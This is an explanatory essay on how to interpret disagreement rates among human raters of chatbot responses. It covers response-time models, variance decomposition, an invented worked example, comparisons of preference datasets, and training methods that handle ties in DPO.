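A rater who is careful 80% of the time and guesses otherwise would reverse 18% of their choices when shown the same pairs again. But even a perfectly careful rater who finds two responses equal reverses half the time. A developer that scored raters on whether they repeat their choices on near-ties would penalize them for honestly finding the responses equal, and raters whose pay depended on the score would have a reason to adopt a simple rule such as choosing the longer response.

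### Response time as a substitute

People usually take longer to choose when the options seem close. If that holds for chatbot responses, the time a rater takes could indicate how close a pair seems to them, without a second rating session.

Psychologists describe such decisions with a drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up in the rater's mind, moving randomly but drifting towards the response that seems better. The rater chooses when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries, one for each response. A larger margin produces a stronger drift, so the evidence reaches the boundary sooner and is less likely to reach the wrong one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the standard formulas for a drift v and boundaries at a distance a from the starting point:

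chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = a × tanh(av) / v

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The average time is longest for a pure tie, when it equals a². If a is 1, the formulas give these values:

| Chance of choosing the better response | Average time, compared with a pure tie |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 73% | 92% |
| 88% | 76% |
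| 98% | 48% |
| 99.8% | 33% |

Response time differs little between a tie and a modest preference but a great deal between a strong preference and a very strong one, so it adds the most information when the choice is nearly certain and gives little information about the size of the margin. In a related result on training, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of a simple linear reward model grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when it learns from choices alone, and that their method avoids this growth by also using response times.

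Their method assumes that all raters share one reward function, so it cannot test whether raters want different things. They also had no response times from people. In their image experiment, they used an existing dataset to simulate both the choices and the response times.

Echenique and colleagues recover the average margin when raters differ by coding each choice as +1 or −1, multiplying it by a weight that is larger for faster decisions, and averaging the results. Their proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before choosing. Without this assumption, a cautious rater with a strong preference could look the same as a hasty one with a weak preference.

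An average margin cannot distinguish indifferent raters from raters whose preferences are evenly divided, but their response times should differ. Under the model, raters who would choose their favorite 98% of the time take about half as long as indifferent raters, whichever response they prefer. Fast decisions on both sides of an even vote would therefore suggest conflicting preferences, if the researcher knew how long indifferent raters normally take.

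The human test in that study used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The researchers estimated the average preference from anonymous choices and compared it with the average they got by analyzing each person separately. On a scale where 1 means the two averages point in exactly the same direction, the method without response times scored about 0.993 to 0.994. Adding response times raised the score to about 0.998, which improved an already close match only slightly.

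Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot responses, because raters have to read them first. MultiPref is one preference dataset that records response times, and Kaufmann and colleagues used them to train reward models. They compared times only within one rater's work and among texts of similar length, and trained the model to give the two responses more widely separated scores when the rater had chosen faster. On simulated data, their method matched standard training with 61 to 83% as many comparisons. On MultiPref's real response times it performed poorly, and they concluded that time was not a useful signal of preference strength in that dataset.

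Response time is a promising substitute for having raters repeat their choices, but so far it has not worked on real choices between chatbot responses. The interface may be the reason. MultiPref's raters also had to report the strength of each preference, judge several separate qualities and explain their choices, so the recorded time covers much more than the choice itself. De Langis and colleagues did find a difference in at least the expected direction, with raters who disagreed reading about 7% more slowly.

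### Dividing the variation between pairs and raters

Researchers can also estimate how much of the variation in people's answers comes from the items they judge, how much from stable differences between raters, and how much from inconsistency within each rater. For forced choices between responses in random order, the two disagreement rates are enough to calculate all three shares:

- differences between pairs: 1 − 2 × disagreement between raters
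- stable differences between raters: 2 × persistent disagreement
- inconsistency within raters: 2 × same-rater disagreement

Suppose different raters disagree 27% of the time, and a repeat study finds that raters contradict their own earlier choices 20% of the time. Differences between pairs then account for 46% of the variation, stable differences between raters for 14%, and raters' inconsistency with themselves for 40%. Without repeats, we would know only that the last two add up to 54%.

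Researchers can detect some persistent disagreement without showing any rater the same pair twice. If one rater chooses the longer response 80% of the time and another does so 30% of the time on similar pairs, they differ in a stable way. Raters can't produce this consistency by remembering earlier answers, because every pair is new to them. But the analysis only finds patterns that the researcher thinks to include, so its estimate of persistent disagreement is a minimum.

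Persistent differences in how raters score single items do not necessarily lead them to choose differently between two responses. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored the emojis that several language models produced for a set of sentences. Differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the variation in scores, and another 22.9% came from raters reacting differently to particular sentences. Both components would cancel out in a choice between two responses to the same prompt, because a habit of giving high scores to everything, or to every model's emojis for one sentence, gives a rater no reason to prefer one model's emojis to another's.

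Among the differences between raters, only those in their reactions to particular models' emojis would affect such a choice. The remaining 32.6% includes at least some of these differences, along with each rater's random inconsistency, and separating the two would require raters to repeat their ratings. These differences can still change the results. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three raters included, first without one of them, and last without another.

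Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analyzed data that include a second round. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, and explained each label. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The researchers' model implies that a typical labeler rejected about 7% of their own earlier labels. The rate was roughly 2% for labelers one standard deviation below the typical rate and roughly 21% for those one standard deviation above it.

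A second model predicted when a label would differ from the consensus. The sentences mattered more than who labeled them (variances of 0.55 and 0.09), which suggests that some items were hard for everyone. But sentences, labelers and rounds together explained less than half of the variation. The estimates of how people differ are also very uncertain because there were only four labelers. The labelers were judging whether one sentence follows from another, and they may have firmer standards for that than raters have for which of two chatbot responses is better.

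## How to read a reported disagreement rate

Very few projects that report a disagreement rate also have raters judge the same pairs twice, so readers usually can't tell how much of the disagreement is persistent. They can still rule out some explanations by checking how the project produced the rate. The first question is whether the rate compares raters with one another, because there is little point in asking why raters disagree until that is known.

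1. Whose choices does the rate compare? Anthropic's 63% agreement rate compares its researchers with the raters they hired. Other rates compare people with AI judges, and those depend on which people the project recruited. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and each agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.
2. How did the project choose the pairs? A rate from evenly matched responses, or from a small shared pool, may not hold for the rest of the data.
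3. Could raters call a tie, and how did the project count ties? In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, individual raters' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, so a dataset's tie rate partly reflects who took part.
4. How much agreement would chance produce? This depends on whether raters had a tie option and how often they used each answer.
5. Did raters report how much better the chosen response was? If so, their scales may not match. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, combined ratings from one company's raters clustered around "better", while those from another company's raters clustered around zero. Nvidia suggests that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the second company's prompts were easier.
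6. Did anyone judge the same pair twice? If not, the persistent part of the disagreement is unknown.
7. Did the project record who made each choice? If it did, researchers can check whether the same people keep taking the same side.

The method of counting ties also affects how large a margin looks. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared three methods. Suppose that 45 of 100 people vote for model A, 35 for model B and 20 call a tie. A's share is 56% if the researcher drops the ties, 55% if each tie counts as half a vote for each model, and 45% if ties count against A. Someone who sees only the first figure would overestimate how easily people distinguish the models.

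### An invented dataset

Suppose two raters see each of 1,000 response pairs and must choose the better response, with no ties allowed. A few weeks later, one of the two judges the same pair again. A separate panel has already sorted the pairs by how much better one response is on average, so these margins do not depend on the raters' votes. All the figures are invented.

| Average margin | Pairs | Disagreement between raters | Same-rater disagreement | Gap |
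|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| Moderate | 300 | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
| Slight | 400 | 45% | 42% | 3 points |

The totals are averages weighted by the number of pairs:

disagreement between raters = 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.4 × 45% = 27.9%

same-rater disagreement = 0.3 × 6% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.4 × 42% = 23.1%

persistent disagreement = 27.9 − 23.1 = 4.8 points

The project would probably publish only the 27.9% disagreement rate, which is close to the rates from OpenAI's early projects. Slight pairs contribute 18 of the 27.9 points, but on these pairs raters contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other. Moderate pairs contribute 3.0 of the 4.8 points of persistent disagreement, so they are the best place for a developer to start looking for conflicting preferences.

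Now suppose raters reverse only 10% of their choices on slight pairs and everything else stays the same. The published rate would still be 27.9%, but same-rater disagreement would fall to 10.3% and persistent disagreement would rise to 17.6 points.

Very different groups of raters could produce these two results. On slight pairs in the first version, nine in ten raters might prefer the same response, with each rater choosing their favorite only 70% of the time. In the second version, about two-thirds might prefer one response and a third the other, with each rater choosing their favorite 95% of the time. The pairs in the second version would then not be near-ties, even though the panel found little difference between the responses on average.

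A repeat study of this size could tell the two versions apart. If all the comparisons are independent, the 95% margin of error on the overall gap is a little under 4 points, so the gap would be between 1 and 9 points in the first version and between 14 and 21 in the second. Slight pairs alone would be harder to draw conclusions about in the first version, because the margin of error on their 3-point gap is about 7 points.

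The disagreement rate also depends on which pairs are chosen. If the same raters judged 600 clear pairs, 300 moderate ones and 100 slight ones, disagreement would fall from 27.9% to 16.8%. In the first version, persistent disagreement would fall only from 4.8 to 4.5 points. A reader who saw only the two disagreement rates might conclude that the second project had hired better raters.

### What the main datasets record

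The best-known datasets differ in which of the seven questions a reader can answer:

| Dataset | Raters per pair | Ties and strength | Choices linked to raters | What one can study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Usually one, with 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool | Nine-point confidence scale | Yes, by OpenAI | Agreement by confidence and kind of pair, within the shared pool |
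| Anthropic's early dataset | One | Eight-point scale without a tie, reduced to a winner and a loser | No | Very little about disagreement among raters |
| MT-bench | One or more | Tie option, no strength rating | Yes | Agreement with and without ties, and between groups of raters |
| PRISM | One | Score from 1 to 100 for each response | Yes | One person's pattern across prompts, but not agreement on a pair |
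| MultiPref | Four | Tie, slight or significant preference | Yes | Agreement by strength, and between experts and crowdworkers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five, with the three most similar ratings kept | Six levels without a tie | Not described | Agreement by strength, after filtering |
| Community Alignment | At least ten for 2,582 prompts | Choice among four responses | Yes | Whether the same people keep taking the same side |

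None of these datasets seems to include planned repeats, where the same rater judges the same pair more than once, so researchers can't use them to measure persistent disagreement directly. Community Alignment may be the best substitute. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected a median of 67 comparisons per rater, compared with 19 in PRISM, and had raters explain 44% of their choices. That makes it easier to find people who consistently choose or reject traditional responses.

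A record of who made each choice is of limited use if no two people judged the same pair. Jha could not compare groups of raters in two other datasets, HelpSteer2 and PRISM. HelpSteer2's original release contained only combined scores. PRISM identifies its participants, but each had a separate conversation, so the comparison was impossible. Jha attributes both failures to discarded identities, which is correct only for HelpSteer2.

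### Three inferences from low agreement

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the guidelines leave the answer open. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements to unclear tasks or to matters of style, but the unclear tasks were users' prompts, not the guidelines. Better guidelines could tell raters how to handle an ambiguous prompt or how much length should matter, but they can't make one of two nearly equal responses better. In the first version of the invented dataset, guidelines that removed every stable difference between raters would reduce disagreement only from 27.9% to 23.1%, unless they also made individual raters more consistent.

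A developer could test the inference by randomly assigning raters to the old guidelines or a clearer version and having both groups judge the same new pairs. The higher agreement that Nvidia reported for HelpSteer2 is weaker evidence, because clearer guidelines were only one of several changes. Some of the rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference* would be easy to test separately, such as penalizing answers in the wrong language and checking whether code had enough comments.

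A second inference, that training merges conflicting wishes, needs more evidence than a low agreement rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a standard reward model merges any differences between raters that are missing from its input, but those differences may not be conflicting wishes. To show that they are, a study would have to give the same raters the same pairs again and find that people on both sides stand by their choices. It would also have to offer a tie option, to rule out that one side is merely indifferent. Records of who made each choice would then show whether the conflict follows a pattern that a developer could act on.

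*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) provides some evidence of what happens when preferences are known to conflict. It studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on response pairs without a separate reward model, using preferences that each expressed a known belief. The trained models did worse on preferences that reflected minority beliefs. *The Sign Estimator* adds that the standard way of combining choices gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. The harm therefore depends on how strongly people feel as well as how many are on each side, and an agreement rate measures neither.

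The third inference, that the raters are careless, may be wrong because even attentive raters can answer without having a settled opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. The inference is appealing because a developer can act on it by replacing the raters, but when Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with others, their reward model did not improve. If those raters had mostly been guessing, removing them should have helped, although the loss of training data may have offset some of the benefit.

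Clear pairs are the best place to look for carelessness, because an attentive rater should have no trouble choosing. In the invented dataset, raters reversed 6% of their choices on these pairs. Under Liu and colleagues' formula for careless raters, choosing at random on about 6% of clear pairs would produce that rate. For the slight pairs in the first version, the formula gives 60%, but those reversals could come from honest indifference as well as carelessness.

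Attention tests provide more direct evidence. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used them for Community Alignment, along with a training phase and checks of raters' written explanations. Such checks matter even more if developers train on choices that users make during their own conversations, as *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes. Usually nobody else judges those responses, so there is no agreement rate to examine.

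### Recording near-ties and deleting them

A developer can raise its agreement rate by deleting close pairs. In the invented dataset, deleting the 400 slight pairs would reduce disagreement from 27.9% to 16.5% without changing any rater's preferences. This would remove only 1.2 of the 4.8 points of persistent disagreement in the first version, but 14 of the 17.6 points in the second, where the developer would lose most of the evidence that its raters want different things.

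A published dataset can include pairs that were left out of training. Nvidia published the HelpSteer3 pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, but did not train its reward models on them. It removed from the dataset the pairs that raters disagreed on most, along with any that even one rater had marked as having no valid response.

Whether near-ties are useful for training is a separate question, and seems to depend on how they are labeled. The low-confidence choices that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020 were worth keeping, perhaps because the raters had noticed small but real differences.

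Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding near-ties, labeled as ordinary wins, to DPO training data made a model's translations worse at nearly every setting they tried. They had a language model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

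The researchers then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with one that allows for ties. In one version, which the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. If response A is better by a margin m, then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(α − m))

chance that B wins = 1 / (1 + exp(α + m))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to about 1.1, so that two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With a margin of 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. Under Bradley-Terry it would win 88% of the time and lose 12%. During training, a recorded win pushes the two responses' scores apart, while a recorded tie pulls them together.

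With this change, adding the tied pairs no longer made the translations worse, and the model became better at recognizing near-ties. At one setting, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but 33% of tied ones, while the new method correctly classified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of tied ones. The model trained without ties usually predicted with near certainty that one of two translations with nearly equal scores was better, so deleting near-ties can leave a model overconfident about them.

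In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report better results than ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of threshold on training sets with up to 30% ties, and their models predicted preferences better than DPO-trained models. In both projects the ties came from automatic scores, so these experiments don't show how well the method works when people decide which pairs are tied.

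Another option is to have the model imitate the preferred response in a close pair without teaching it to avoid the other one. Pang, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) for the 7,387 closest pairs in UltraFeedback, and used DPO for the rest. The closest pairs were probably exact ties, since about the same number of pairs have identical scores. On a test that adjusts for response length, an AI judge preferred this model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's 14.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% for a model trained only with DPO.

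Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across three benchmarks, but on one of them the same model won only 16.6% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 20.4%. The method is also sensitive to which pairs count as close. When the researchers applied it to the closest 18,653 pairs, the 14.4% fell to 6.5%.

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a method that lets evaluators decline to pick a winner when they can't reliably tell two responses apart, then sorts these ties into "both good" and "both bad". Two equally clear and correct explanations of photosynthesis would be "both good", and two that invent the same false fact would be "both bad". A forced choice would treat one response in each pair as better. With the two groups kept separate, training can steer the model towards responses like those in the "both good"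 group while limiting unreliable updates from choices that are close to guesses.

The paper reports that chatbots were better aligned when trained on labels from small AI models that could call a tie than on labels from larger models or human experts who had to pick a winner. This supports giving evaluators a tie option, but it doesn't show that small models judge better than people, because the experts apparently didn't have that option. The researchers also found ties in existing datasets without relabeling the pairs, so developers may be able to use some of the near-ties they already have.

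Ties can be worth collecting on purpose. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* proposes finding pairs of equally good responses and labeling the winner at random, or including each pair twice with opposite winners. If one response in each pair looks more convincing but wins only half the time, the model learns to give less weight to looking convincing.

Ordinary forced choices would have the same effect if raters broke ties at random, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes. But raters who can't decide may pick the longer or more polished response, and a model trained on those choices would learn to favor length and polish. A tie option lets these raters avoid adding that bias.
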